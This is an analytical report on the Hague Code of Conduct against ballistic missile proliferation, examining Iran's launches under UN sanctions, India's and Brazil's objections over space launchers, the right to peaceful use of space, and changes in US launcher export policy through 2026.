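Resolution 1929 left Iran almost no lawful way to launch a satellite. It banned any launch that used ballistic missile technology and made no exception for civilian payloads. The ban plainly covered the Safir launcher, whose first stage came from the Shahab-3 missile family. The Security Council had therefore imposed on Iran, in binding form, the kind of restriction on peaceful launches that objectors accused the Code of imposing.

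The 2015 wording weakened the ban in three ways. First, it replaced the ban with a request, since most lawyers read "called upon" as not binding. Second, it changed the test from what a missile could do to what it was designed to do. Outsiders can estimate capability from a rocket's size and range, but design is partly a question of intention, and Iran maintained that it did not seek nuclear weapons and so had designed no missile to carry them. Third, the word "such" applied the same test to the clause on launches. A critic of a Simorgh launch now had to show that the technology came from a missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead, not just from any missile.

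Western governments thought they could show that the suspicion was justified. They argued that Iran's launchers used nearly the same technology as missiles able to carry a nuclear payload, and they could cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which in 2011 had described Iranian studies on fitting a new payload into the Shahab-3's nose. Iran replied that the resolution did not cover space launches, and Russia sided with Iran. The Council never settled the dispute, and the resolution's wording made it almost impossible to do so.

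The stricter wording does not seem to have restrained Iran's launches any better. Iran put satellites into orbit on the Safir in 2011, 2012 and 2015, while resolution 1929 was in force. The resolution also obliged other states to prevent transfers of technology, which may have slowed the work by cutting off foreign parts and advice, but Iran did not give up launchers.

According to Brockmann in *Arms control, non-proliferation and use of missiles*, the request in resolution 2231 lapsed on 18 October 2023. For almost two years afterwards, Iran faced no UN limits on missiles or launchers. Brockmann also saw signs that Russia might be cooperating more closely with Iran on missile and launcher technology in return for drones and other weapons. Russia subscribes to the Code, so the vigilance clause applied to such help, but the Code allows other subscribers only to ask about it.

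### The disputed return of the earlier resolutions

Resolution 2231 contained an unusual mechanism called snapback. If a participant in the nuclear deal told the Council that another had seriously broken it, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto continued relief, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions returning.

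Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025, citing Iran's breaches of the deal. Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* records that only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted on 19 September to extend the relief. Iran's foreign minister offered inspectors limited access to its enrichment sites. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* reports that the Europeans wanted full access, an account of about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and direct talks between Iran and the United States. A week after the 19 September vote, Russia and China asked for six more months. Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025) reports that they lost by nine votes to four, with two abstentions.

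The United States announced on the evening of 27 September that six resolutions were back in force, including Resolution 1929. Its statement, reproduced by Iran Watch, lists the ban on using ballistic missile technology among the restored measures. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, called the decision "unfair, unjust and illegal", Rudaw reported. Russia's ambassador, quoted by Iran International, said the three European states had "grossly violated the procedure" for disputes under the deal. Russia and China said they would not recognise the restoration, according to *UN Reinstates Iran Sanctions After European Snapback Trigger* on the news aggregator Particle.news.

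Governments therefore disagree about whether Iran may legally launch satellites. The United States and the Europeans hold that resolution 1929, adopted in 2010, applies again and makes any launch on an Iranian rocket derived from a missile unlawful, whatever it carries. Iran, Russia and China say the Security Council's missile limits ended in 2023. The disagreement matters most for Russia, because the resolution would require it to withhold from Iran the launcher technology that Brockmann suspected it of sharing.

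None of this depends on the Code. Even if Iran subscribed and filed every notice on time, the Americans and Europeans would still regard its launches as prohibited.

### Launches and plans up to October 2026

Iran has recently launched satellites on both its own rockets and Russian ones. In September 2024, its Qaem-100 rocket launched the Chamran satellite, which tested manoeuvres in orbit. That December, its Simorgh rocket lifted its heaviest payload so far, about 300 kilograms, including a small space tug called Saman that is meant to carry satellites to higher orbits. But Russian Soyuz rockets launched Nahid-2, the communications satellite that Salarieh counts among the programme's main successes, in July 2025 and the Paya imaging satellite that December.

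Iran buys launches from Russia, which is close to what the Code's drafters once thought of offering, but it has also kept its own launchers. A sceptic can say this shows that the launchers have a military purpose, since Iran evidently doesn't need them to reach orbit. Iran's answer is that it wants independence. *World Space Week* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, celebrates a programme built "under sanctions", and such a country has good reason not to rely on one foreign supplier. This argument explains the Simorgh, but not why the IRGC needs its own solid-fuel launchers.

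Iran's enemies have also treated the IRGC's programme as a military target. In October 2024 an Israeli attack damaged the base at Shahroud, where the IRGC makes solid-fuel rocket motors and launches satellites. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, two months before the Europeans started the snapback process.

Salarieh was still announcing expansion at the start of October 2026. In Tehran Times' *Iran marks historic milestones in space industry, expands indigenous satellite capabilities*, he credits the Defence Ministry, universities and private firms, and says that a new imaging satellite, Pars-2, is complete. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian Space Agency head announces ongoing development in satellites, data* reports that he expects a new launch site at Chabahar, on the south-eastern coast, to open within months. Mehr News Agency reports that Pars-2 is on the launch programme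 and that details will follow. Western governments will call the launch a breach of resolution 1929 if Pars-2 flies on a Simorgh, but they will have a much weaker case if the same satellite flies on another Soyuz.

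## What do India and Brazil show about the space objection?

India and Brazil objected to the Code's treatment of space launchers more plainly than any other government, and neither joined in 2002. India subscribed in June 2016, although the clauses it disliked had not changed. Brazil stayed out, even though it had given up military missiles in 1995 and belonged to the MTCR. India's decision is hard to explain if the objection was a matter of principle. A bargaining position, which a government would give up once it could get launcher technology another way, would explain India's decision better than Brazil's.

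### India's complaint in 2002

Ahlström says India objected throughout the drafting to any suggestion that launchers and missiles were technically equivalent, because it expected the comparison to harm civilian cooperation. When India announced it would not join, it said the final text referred to missile development and launchers "without the proper distinction". It found this "amalgamation" hard to accept, along with "the implied questioning of the right to peaceful uses of technology". Kerr dates the statement to 15 November 2002, ten days before the Code's launch, in *Code of Conduct Aims to Stop Ballistic Missile Proliferation*.

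Smith called the complaint "a little spurious". He said the text carefully distinguishes the two kinds of rocket, mentions launchers only because they are technically similar to missiles, and endorses the right to use space peacefully. Kerr adds that the final version dropped the previous draft's statement that "similarities" existed between launcher and missile programmes. India had therefore won a small change in the wording but still refused to join.

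Smith is right about the literal complaint, but his reply is weaker against the charge of "implied questioning". A text can distinguish launchers from missiles and still cast suspicion on launchers, as the vigilance clause does.

Smith thought the real grievance was access to technology. The Code recognised that launchers had peaceful uses but did not offer launcher technology to states that joined. India's other statements support him. In October 2002 it told the UN that export controls by "select groups of countries" had done "immense damage" to peaceful development. In November its foreign ministry gave a second reason for refusing the Code, saying that the Code's political thrust resembled that of the "existing discriminatory non-proliferation and technology denial regimes" (quoted in Smith 2003, *Preparing the Ground for Modest Steps*).

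India had direct experience of those regimes. In 1992 the United States sanctioned India and a Russian supplier over a deal for cryogenic engines, which burn super-cold liquid propellants (Nayan and Kolås, 2016, *India's Membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime*). The Code did not exist then. India already gave notice of its missile tests, so the Code's reporting duties were not the obstacle to its joining in 2002.

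Japan put the opposing case to the UN, arguing that launcher and missile technologies are inherently similar, so a country that claims to be building launchers should comply fully with the treaties on weapons of mass destruction. India did not meet that condition. It had tested nuclear weapons and could have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only by giving them up.

### How India came to subscribe

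India's position shifted through its relations with the United States. In July 2005 the two governments announced a civil nuclear deal, in which India promised to align its export controls with those of the MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the equivalent body for nuclear goods. According to Biswas (2015), in *India in the Missile Technology Control Regime*, the understanding behind the deal was that India would support non-proliferation from outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and receive the same benefits as other states with advanced nuclear technology.

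India passed a new export-control law that year and told the MTCR in September 2008 that it would follow the group's guidelines. In November 2010 President Obama backed Indian membership of the MTCR, the NSG and two other supplier groups. According to Biswas, the United States removed all of India's defence and space organisations from its Entity List in January 2011. American firms need special licences to export controlled goods to organisations on that list.

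India applied to join the MTCR in June 2015, saying that its space programme was suffering because it was not a member. Italy blocked the application that October over an unrelated matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *India Joins Ballistic Missile Initiatives* (2016). India subscribed to the Code on 1 June 2016, according to the US State Department. On 27 June the MTCR (2016) announced that India was its 35th member.

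India did not have to join the Code before joining the MTCR. Biswas points out that the MTCR judges applicants on their export controls, and cites Brazil as a member that had refused the Code. Subscribing was a gesture that required little of India, made to governments that doubted whether a nuclear-armed state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty belonged in the supplier groups. Biswas names Ireland, the Netherlands and Switzerland as unenthusiastic, and all three were subscribers. An official familiar with India's bid told the Arms Control Association that one of its "primary motivations" was to strengthen India's case for entering the NSG. If so, the gesture failed in its larger aim, because the NSG did not admit India at its meeting that month.

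India's own launchers had meanwhile made foreign help less important. In May 2003, six months after refusing the Code, India launched a 1,825-kilogram satellite towards geosynchronous orbit, a far heavier load and a far higher orbit than the SLV-3 could manage. India waited another thirteen years to subscribe, so the maturity of its launchers does not explain the timing, though it helps to explain why India gave up so little by subscribing.

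It also gave India an interest in the rules as a supplier. Biswas calls India a potential major exporter of missiles and related technology, and Nayan and Kolås say that Indian industry can make items in both categories of the MTCR's control list. Such a country has more reason to want a say over the list and less reason to fear a clause about foreign assistance.

### What India gained, and what it stopped saying

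The Code gave India access to other subscribers' notices and declarations, but no technology. MTCR membership did not guarantee any either. The group says that its guidelines "do not distinguish between exports to Partners and exports to non-Partners", and that no member has to supply another. Biswas criticised the Indian press for promising "world-class technology". He expected only that other members would grant Indian buyers exceptions and licences more readily.

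India's more certain gain was a vote in the MTCR. The regime decides by consensus, so India can now block changes to the control list and the admission of new members, including China and Pakistan.

In 2002 India condemned "technology denial regimes", but in 2016 it joined the MTCR, the regime that had restricted its launchers. Membership also limited India's own exports. Nayan and Kolås describe the MTCR's "no-undercut" policy, under which a member must consult the others before selling an item that one of them has refused to export. The strong presumption against exporting complete launchers now applies to India's sales too.

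India had refused the Code, the milder of the two arrangements, but later accepted both it and the MTCR in a single month. This counts heavily against the idea that India objected on principle to pairing launchers with missiles, because the MTCR places the two in the same category. Speier complained to Kerr in 2002 that the Code's controls on launchers were weaker than the MTCR's.

India does not seem to have said that its objection had been met. The assurances it gave when it subscribed were about missiles. Foreign ministry spokesman Vikas Swarup said that national security would not suffer "in any manner", and the ministry made clear that the Agni missile programme would continue, according to Scroll.in's *India subscribes to Hague Code of Conduct against ballistic missile proliferation*.

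India's *HCoC 19th Annual Regular Meeting* (2020), a statement to the other subscribers, reports that India gives notice of both missile and space launches and supports efforts to make the Code universal. It does not mention the old objection about peaceful space use. The only clause it quotes at length is the one limiting assistance for foreign missile programmes. India may have had in mind China's alleged help to Pakistan, though it named neither country.

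### Brazil's exchange

Brazil began developing a satellite launcher in 1965, according to *The Brazilian Export Control System* (Zaborsky, 2003). In the 1980s two Brazilian companies, Avibras and Orbita, were also working on ballistic missiles with ranges of 150 to 1,000 kilometres. *The HCoC and Latin America* (Maitre and Héau, 2021) says that both companies based these missiles on Brazil's Sonda sounding rockets, so American worries about a link between space research and weapons had some foundation.

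Brazil scrapped the missiles in the early 1990s. Zaborsky gives three reasons. Civilian governments had come to power in Brazil and in its rival Argentina, which reduced the threat. Brazilian engineers were struggling with larger engines and guidance. Brazil also hoped that joining the MTCR would bring it technology for its satellite launcher, the VLS.

American policy offered only limited grounds for that hope. Before Brazil joined, Washington had persuaded France not to let the launch company Arianespace transfer rocket-motor technology for the VLS. In 1993 the Clinton administration said it would not support launcher programmes in countries outside the MTCR or "encourage" new ones in member countries, but would consider exports to members' peaceful programmes case by case. Brazil was the first country to test this policy. In August 1995 President Fernando Henrique Cardoso declared that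 Brazil did not intend to make, import or export long-range ballistic missiles. Brazil passed an export-control law on 10 October and joined the MTCR on 27 October.

Brazil had thus given up missiles but kept its launcher, hoping for technology that nobody had promised it. Zaborsky says that distrust continued after it joined. By 2003 Washington no longer expected Brazil to turn the VLS into a missile, but it doubted that Brazil could keep sensitive technology from reaching others. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Rockets and Missiles* (2004) still warned that a successful launch could let Brazil convert the VLS into an intercontinental missile sooner.

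The VLS never had that success. It failed in November 1997 and December 1999. In August 2003 an engine on the third rocket ignited on the launch pad, killing 20 people by Zaborsky's count and 21 by the Wisconsin Project's. Maitre and Héau write that the VLS launched a satellite in 1997, but Zaborsky, writing much closer to the event, lists that flight as a failure. Maitre and Héau also say Brazil later turned to a smaller launcher, the VLM, which it is developing with Germany.

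### The Alcântara agreement

Brazil's main launch site, Alcântara, lies 2.3 degrees south of the equator, where the Earth's rotation adds nearly as much speed to a rocket as it can anywhere. In April 2000 Brazil and the United States signed a technology safeguards agreement that would have let American companies launch satellites there. Its supporters expected it to bring in about 30 million dollars a year.

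Brazil had joined the MTCR partly to get help with its launcher, but according to Zaborsky, the agreement with the United States prohibited it from spending the launch fees on developing rockets. The agreement also ruled out transfers of sensitive technology, let the US government decide who could enter certain areas, and forbade Brazilian customs officers to inspect sealed containers. An American official involved in the negotiations explained that "encouraging the development of Brazil's own rocket program…is against our policy".

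Some members of Brazil's Congress said the agreement gave up part of the national territory. An American diplomat suspected some politicians of playing an "anti-American card", because Congress seemed ready to approve a similar agreement with Ukraine. The Brazilian government withdrew the American agreement from Congress in May 2003. In March 2019, Brazil and the United States signed a new agreement, which Brazil's Congress approved later that year.

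### Why Brazil refused the Code

The dispute over Alcântara was still going on when Brazil decided not to join the Code. In April 2003 Foreign Ministry officials told Zaborsky that Brazil had stayed out because European Union countries had dominated the drafting and the debate, leaving it little chance to shape the text, and because the final version did too little to promote international cooperation in space. Biswas reports a more direct version of the space objection, that signing could hinder the development of Brazil's launchers.

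Brazil's complaint about the drafting is surprising at first, because Brazil was one of the MTCR members that wrote the Code. The Helsinki and Ottawa drafts both paired space launchers with missiles, and Brazil evidently did not block them. Brazil's two reasons fit what happened after Ottawa, when the EU took over and the cooperation section disappeared. They suggest that Brazil objected more to the missing promise of cooperation than to the pairing, although a government may let a draft pass without intending to sign the final text.

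Even so, the deleted section would have done little for a country with a launcher and no missiles. Barré and Maitre say that the Code is not intended to impede national space programmes, and Brazil could not escape the vigilance clause by refusing to subscribe. Staying out is therefore better understood as a protest than as a way to protect a space programme.

Maitre and Héau argue that the Code could help Latin American space programmes by removing doubt about their purpose. Brazil has reason to be sceptical, because other governments still had doubts after it had renounced missiles, passed an export-control law and accepted nuclear inspections. An annual declaration would add little to that record.

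Maitre and Héau list Brazil among the non-subscribers as of December 2022, when the Code had 143 members. Brazil almost certainly remains outside in October 2026, since membership had risen only to 145 by August 2026. São Tomé and Príncipe joined in August 2023, according to NTI's *Hague Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation*. The other new member had joined by October 2024, and Brazil was still explaining its vote on the Code at the UN that autumn. Brazil has mostly supported the Code there, voting for eight of the ten General Assembly resolutions on it between 2004 and 2022 and abstaining on those of 2004 and 2014.

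### A principle or a bargaining position?

| | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | Kept them | Renounced them in 1995 |
| Own launcher | In orbit since 1980 | Three VLS failures, 1997–2003 |
| Main complaints about the Code | No proper distinction between rockets; resembles technology denial | Too little space cooperation; EU dominated the drafting |
| Joined the MTCR | June 2016 | October 1995 |
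| Joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group | Not admitted in June 2016 | April 1996 |
| Subscribed to the Code | June 2016 | No |

India and Brazil both joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which treats space launchers and missiles together, so neither country's behaviour fits a principled objection to doing so. A principle of fair access to technology is a more plausible explanation, and India stated one in 2002 on behalf of developing countries in general. But India later agreed to help enforce the regime's controls, and it subscribed to the Code without securing any change for countries still trying to build a launcher.

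The bargaining explanation fits India better, though India seems to have wanted more than easier access to parts. If that had been its only aim, it could have subscribed to the Code in 2011, when the United States took India's space organisations off the Entity List. It waited until its applications to the supplier groups were pending and a sign of good conduct might help them. The prospect of recognition as a responsible supplier seems to have finally persuaded it to subscribe. Its earlier grievance could still have been sincere, since the sanctions and licensing restrictions were real.

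Brazil's continued refusal to subscribe to the Code is weak evidence of a principled objection, because a government that was bargaining would also have held out. MTCR membership had not brought the help with launchers that Brazil hoped for, so its grievance remained. Brazil also had nothing obvious to gain by subscribing. It already belonged to the MTCR and the NSG, which India was trying to join in 2016, and nobody was offering technology in return for joining the Code.

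Brazil's record on other arms control regimes is mixed. Its diplomats dismissed the Australia Group, which controls exports useful for chemical and biological weapons, as a "club" of selected members, and they complained that the Biological Weapons Convention did too little for scientific cooperation. Yet Brazil joined the MTCR and NSG, which are equally selective, and Zaborsky says that access to nuclear and space technology was one of its two main motives for joining.

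Argentina had the same complaint about export controls but subscribed to the Code anyway. Maitre and Héau report that it has since been developing an orbital launcher, the Tronador. A grievance about launcher technology was therefore not enough to keep a country out, and Brazil's resentment of how the EU handled the text may have mattered as much.

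## Has the Code kept any state from the peaceful use of space?

No state is known to have given up a satellite launch or a launcher programme because of the Hague Code. Governments have often refused to share launcher technology, but under export controls older than the Code or, in South Korea's case, under a bilateral agreement. The peaceful-use objection may still be right in a weaker form, since a supplier may find it easier to refuse a request now that 145 states have endorsed vigilance towards launchers.

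The objection makes four claims: that states have a right to use space peacefully, that this right covers rockets as well as satellites and their data, that the Code burdens the right, and that the burden is unjustified. The law strongly supports a right to use space but gives much less support to a claim on other countries' rocket technology. There is little evidence that the Code itself hinders any state's peaceful use of space.

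### The right to use space

The right to use space peacefully comes from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article I makes space "free for exploration and use by all States without discrimination of any kind", and says that this use shall benefit all countries, whatever their level of economic or scientific development. The treaty binds its parties, and the Code's subscribers promise to ratify or otherwise comply with it. A government therefore can't use the Code to argue that another state has lost this freedom.

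The Outer Space Treaty allows more than the phrase "peaceful use" suggests. It reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for exclusively peaceful purposes, but in orbit it bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, so a state may launch a military reconnaissance satellite without breaking it.

The treaty is less clear about what countries must do for one another. Article I calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind", but it does not say how much anyone must share, with whom, or by what procedure. Maitre and Brillatz-Moreau write that the treaty acknowledges space as "a common heritage of humankind", which might suggest a duty to share what space yields. However, the phrase about common heritage comes from the Moon Agreement of 1979, which no major launching country has ratified.

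The Code's principle on space says that states "should not be excluded" from the benefits, but does not call this a right. The UN General Assembly's 2024 draft resolution repeats that principle almost word for word, but refers to "the right to use space for peaceful purposes" when it invites states outside the Code to join. Its sponsors included France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, all of which control launcher exports through the MTCR. These governments accept that the right exists, so the dispute is about what it includes.

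### Whether the right covers rockets

Article I does not mention rockets, but the freedom to use space would mean little if other states could forbid a country to fly there. The natural reading is that each state may build and launch its own rockets. Article VII fits this reading because it makes a state liable for damage if it "launches or procures the launching" of an object, which treats flying one's own rocket and paying for someone else's as equally normal ways to use space.

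A state's freedom to build a launcher does not entitle it to help from others. Under the treaty, states must encourage cooperation in scientific investigation, but they do not have to sell an engine or explain how to make one.

The text that best supports the objectors is the UN's 1996 declaration on space cooperation, to which the Code's subscribers confirm their commitment. Its goals for cooperation include fostering "relevant and appropriate space capabilities in interested States" and making it easier to exchange expertise and technology. A launcher is surely a space capability. But the declaration also leaves states free to decide all aspects of their own participation and calls for exchange on a "mutually acceptable" basis, so it allows a supplier to decline to help. It is also a General Assembly resolution and therefore not binding.

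The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty goes much further, with two promises that no text on space makes about launchers. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop the research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Because the right includes production, it covers making the technology as well as consuming the electricity. The treaty's parties also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information".

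| Text | Binding | On use | On technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Yes | Space is free for all states to explore and use | Encourages scientific cooperation, with no duty to supply |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes | "Inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy | Parties undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" |
| UN declaration, 1996 | No | Cooperation should benefit all states, especially developing ones | Exchange on a "mutually acceptable" basis |
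| Hague Code, 2002 | No | States "should not be excluded" from the benefits of space | Vigilance before helping another country's launcher programme |
| UN draft resolution on the Code, 2024 | No | "Right to use space for peaceful purposes" | Cooperation must not contribute to the spread of missiles |

The nuclear treaty could grant more because it was a bargain. States without nuclear weapons agreed never to acquire them and accepted international inspections, and Article IV was part of what they got in return. The Code's subscribers do not renounce missiles or accept inspections. A government that wants an Article IV for space would have to say what it offers in exchange. The only draft provision that resembled such a bargain, the cooperation section, was dropped in 2002.

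Suppliers have refused to sell nuclear technology even though Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty names a right to peaceful nuclear energy. After India's nuclear test of 1974, supplier countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines ask for restraint in selling equipment to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Iran has argued for years that Article IV entitles it to enrich uranium, and Western governments have disagreed. An equivalent article in the Hague Code would have given Brazil or India stronger grounds for complaint, but it probably would not have persuaded suppliers to sell them a rocket engine.

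### The cost of reporting

The Code imposes very little on a country's own launches. A space agency that launches five rockets a year has to send the other subscribers five short notices and one annual declaration.

The notices reveal little that is secret. In August 2026, the United States and its partners called for 24 hours' notice with the same details the Code asks for, and also for clear warnings to sailors and pilots, according to RTTNews' *US And Allies Call On All Countries To Notify Ahead* (2026). Space agencies normally issue such warnings already because spent rocket stages fall into the sea, so anyone who reads the warnings knows roughly when and where a rocket will fly.

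Gokce reports that the governments behind that call said regular notice does "not constrain any nation's military development or operational needs". They have an interest in saying so, and China evidently disagrees about missile tests. The claim is easier to believe for satellite launches, since most operators announce them for their customers' benefit.

The burden of giving notice grows with the number of flights, so it is heaviest for the countries best able to manage it. The White House's *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026) sets a goal of supporting more than 1,000 launches and re-entries a year in the United States by 2030. If half of those were launches, the country would send about ten notices a week. The policy also orders a study of launching within 48 hours of a need arising. Even the 24 hours' notice that the United States wants from other countries would barely fit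 into that schedule.

Subscribers also have some say in what they report. In his speech at the Code's launch, Bolton said that American notices would follow proposals then under negotiation with Russia, "including on the question of which launches are to be notified". Smith records that Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, then the Dutch foreign minister, could point only to "peer pressure" as a means of making states comply. Even that pressure works mostly out of public view, because subscribers file their documents on a platform for one another and outsiders can't easily count who files.

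Maitre and Brillatz-Moreau conclude that subscribing "in no way restricts" a country's space capabilities. This is nearly true of a programme that needs no foreign help, but too strong for one that needs it, because the Code's principle on space also covers "related cooperation", which must not contribute to the spread of missiles. Any serious harm would therefore come from suppliers refusing sales, which could affect countries whether or not they subscribe to the Code.

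### Argentina and the older controls

Argentina made the clearest complaint of any subscriber about refused technology. At the Code's launch conference in The Hague, Smith reports, both Argentina and Ukraine said that the Code must not block access to launcher technology. Germany and Britain replied that it did not block peaceful uses, and Britain added that it might strengthen cooperation.

Argentina was already being refused launcher technology when the Code came into effect, on the day the conference opened, so the Code can't have caused those refusals. Argentina's delegate asked that the Code not make an existing problem worse.

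The American policy of 1993, which also disappointed Brazil, explains much of that problem. Washington would not encourage "new" launcher programmes in MTCR member countries. According to Van Diepen, in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, "new" meant programmes that Washington had not supported before the MTCR began. In practice it generally exported only to the launcher programmes of the European Space Agency and Japan. Joining the MTCR, as Argentina had, did not make a new launcher eligible.

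The MTCR's rules did not require governments to refuse every launcher export, because a government can overcome the group's presumption against such exports when it has good reason to. Sean Wilson, a former White House space official, writes in *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the United States turned the presumption into "a policy of denial" even for close allies. The strictest refusals thus came from the US reading of the MTCR, which the United States had applied for nine years before the Code existed.

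The other main episodes also point away from the Code.

| Country | What other governments restricted | Basis | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Solid fuel for launchers | Guidelines agreed with the United States | 1979–2020 |
| India | Cryogenic engines from Russia | US sanctions | 1992 |
| Brazil | Rocket-motor technology from France | US pressure on France | Before October 1995 |
| Argentina | Launcher technology | Export controls | Before November 2002 |
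| Iran | All launches using ballistic missile technology | UN Security Council | From 2010, with a disputed gap after 2015 |

Only the measures against Iran began after 2002, and they were based on the Security Council's legal powers. The table covers the countries that complained most about launcher technology, but it is not a full list of refusals, since companies and governments rarely publicise a licence they failed to get.

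### South Korea's forty-year limit

South Korea belongs to the Code but accepted tighter limits on its launchers than the Code would have required. The missile guidelines it agreed with the United States in 1979 restricted even non-military space rockets, according to The Korea Times (2021). *South Korea to Pursue Military Satellites* (Davenport, 2020) traces the ban on solid fuel to the same agreement.

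The United States relaxed the limits on South Korea's missiles long before those on its space launchers. In 2012 the two governments raised the permitted missile range from 300 to 800 kilometres, but Asia Economy's *Why Did the United States Hold Back Korea So Much?* notes that they left the rules for launchers unchanged. In 2017 they removed the limit on the weight a missile could carry. Launchers stayed under the old rules until July 2020 (Carnegie Endowment 2020).

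That order is easier to understand given how much missiles and space launchers have in common, though it looks perverse if the aim was to restrain weapons and leave space alone. A missile with a range of 800 kilometres can cover North Korea but only the nearer parts of China, Japan and Russia, while a large solid-fuel launcher could become the basis of a missile with a far longer range. The guidelines therefore treated the civilian rocket as the greater risk.

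South Korean engineers worked around the limits. Their Nuri launcher burns kerosene and liquid oxygen in all three stages, a combination that the Carnegie Endowment calls poorly suited to anything except reaching orbit. South Korea also turned to Russia rather than the United States, its ally, for launcher technology, partly because of US policy under the MTCR, according to CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies*. Russia built the first stage of the Naro rocket, which gave South Korea its first successful launch into orbit in January 2013.

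Russia and South Korea had both subscribed to the Code by then, and Russia was also a member of the MTCR. The vigilance clause applied to the whole Naro project but did not stop it. The Code left Russia to judge whether South Korea was a safe customer, and Russia could reasonably have decided that it was because it was in good standing with the nuclear treaty.

The limits ended in two steps. On 28 July 2020 South Korea's presidential office announced that the country could use solid fuel in launchers (Ryu and Son, 2020, *Complete Lift of Solid Fuel Usage Restrictions for Space Launch Vehicles*). A ban on converting liquid-fuel engines to military use remained until 21 May 2021, when the South Korean and US presidents ended the guidelines (Kim, 2021, *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea*). The science ministry said that this gave the country complete autonomy over its launchers. South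 Korea belonged to the Code during the last part of this period, but leaving it would not have lifted the limits.

Officials said in 2020 that they would use the new solid-fuel rockets to launch military satellites that would watch North Korea. The Outer Space Treaty permits this, but the plan weakens the argument that launcher technology is purely civilian.

### Subscribers with launchers

The few available cases give no sign that the Code has held back space programmes, since its subscribers have not had more trouble reaching orbit than the states that stayed outside. Barré and Maitre, in their brief for the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, name Iran, North Korea, South Korea and New Zealand as the four latest countries to reach orbit. Two of the four subscribe to the Code. India, which subscribed in 2016, has continued to launch its own rockets.

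Barré and Maitre also list six countries whose current work could lead to a launcher. Argentina, Australia, South Africa and Turkey subscribe to the Code, while Brazil and Indonesia do not. Argentina has continued with the Tronador despite its 2002 complaint.

This comparison is evidence against the claim that subscribing keeps a country out of space, but it can't prove that the Code is harmless. The successful subscribers are mostly on good terms with the countries that sell rocket technology, and those relations may have outweighed any difficulty the Code caused. Iran and North Korea reached orbit under heavy sanctions, so their success is weak evidence of what an ordinary country outside the Code would experience.

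### American policy since January 2025

On 3 January 2025 President Biden changed the policy that had applied since 1993. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025) says that the United States will consider exports for launchers case by case for "select and vetted partner space programs", whether governments or companies run them. The United States still refuses to export complete production facilities, as the MTCR requires, and its general policy is still not to support long-range military missiles in countries outside the MTCR.

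The fact sheet repeats an old assurance that the MTCR is "not designed to impede national space programs", as long as these "could not contribute" to delivering weapons of mass destruction. Read literally, the condition cancels the assurance, because almost any launcher could contribute something to a missile. The new policy gives the assurance some practical meaning by taking into account who the partner is and how well it controls its own exports.

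Van Diepen dislikes the change because he thinks it separates launchers from missiles. The United States had long treated the two as interchangeable and used that argument against the launchers of Iran and North Korea. By his reading, it may now help launcher programmes in some countries outside the MTCR while still refusing to help with their missiles. He expects other suppliers to claim the same discretion and help their own friends, including America's adversaries, under the label of space cooperation.

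India asked in 2002 for a "proper distinction" between space launch vehicles and ballistic missiles. The United States now makes one in its policy, but only for partners it has approved. This does little to advance the principle India stated, because countries without that approval are in the same position as before.

It is uncertain how much has changed in practice. In March 2025 a US official called the policy "a big change" and said the United States could now approve many exports it had "denied before", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Has Removed Big Barrier to Space Launch Vehicle Exports, Official Says* (2025). The official added that approval would not be automatic, because licensing staff would still consider whether a buyer might divert the technology to a military programme.

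President Trump's space transportation policy of 20 August 2026 continues in the same direction. It requires the State and Commerce Departments to update export controls by 18 December 2026 so that American companies can sell more launch technology to "allies and partners". Wilson regards the shift as bipartisan but says officials have mostly not written it into the detailed regulations that companies must follow. A proposed State Department rule of 1 October 2026 would amend four categories of the US arms list, according to The Legal 500's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Omnibus Amendments Proposed Rule* (2026). It would not change the category that covers launch vehicles.

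Neither the 2025 fact sheet nor the 2026 policy names the Hague Code. The United States tightened and then loosened its controls on launcher exports by reinterpreting the MTCR. When it loosened them, the Code's text had not changed in 22 years.

The United Arab Emirates has ballistic missiles and, according to the Ballistic Missile Non-Proliferation Youth Group's 2025 list, has not subscribed to the Code. Staying outside the Code did not prevent the United States from lifting several missile-related restrictions on exports to the country in July 2026, as the National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* explains. The US Commerce Department cited the country's status as a major defence partner and its promises to protect American technology. Many space items still need separate approval from the State Department, so the change did not give the country unrestricted access to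 launchers.

### Whether the Code makes refusals easier

A defender of the objection can accept all of this and reply that the Code does harm indirectly. A supplier refusing a sale under the MTCR could once cite only the agreement of a few dozen supplier states. Now it can also cite the agreement of 145 states on the need for vigilance, which makes it harder for the buyer to call the refusal a cartel's decision.

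Smith (2017), in *The Hague Code of Conduct*, lists four motives behind the Code, including the need to give MTCR controls more legitimacy among states outside the group. He also describes a possible benefit of a voluntary missile agreement, which is that if a country with a suspect nuclear programme declined to join, others would find it easier to identify that country as a threat. By that logic, a government that refuses to join the Code because it wants to defend its civilian launcher may attract the suspicion it objects to.

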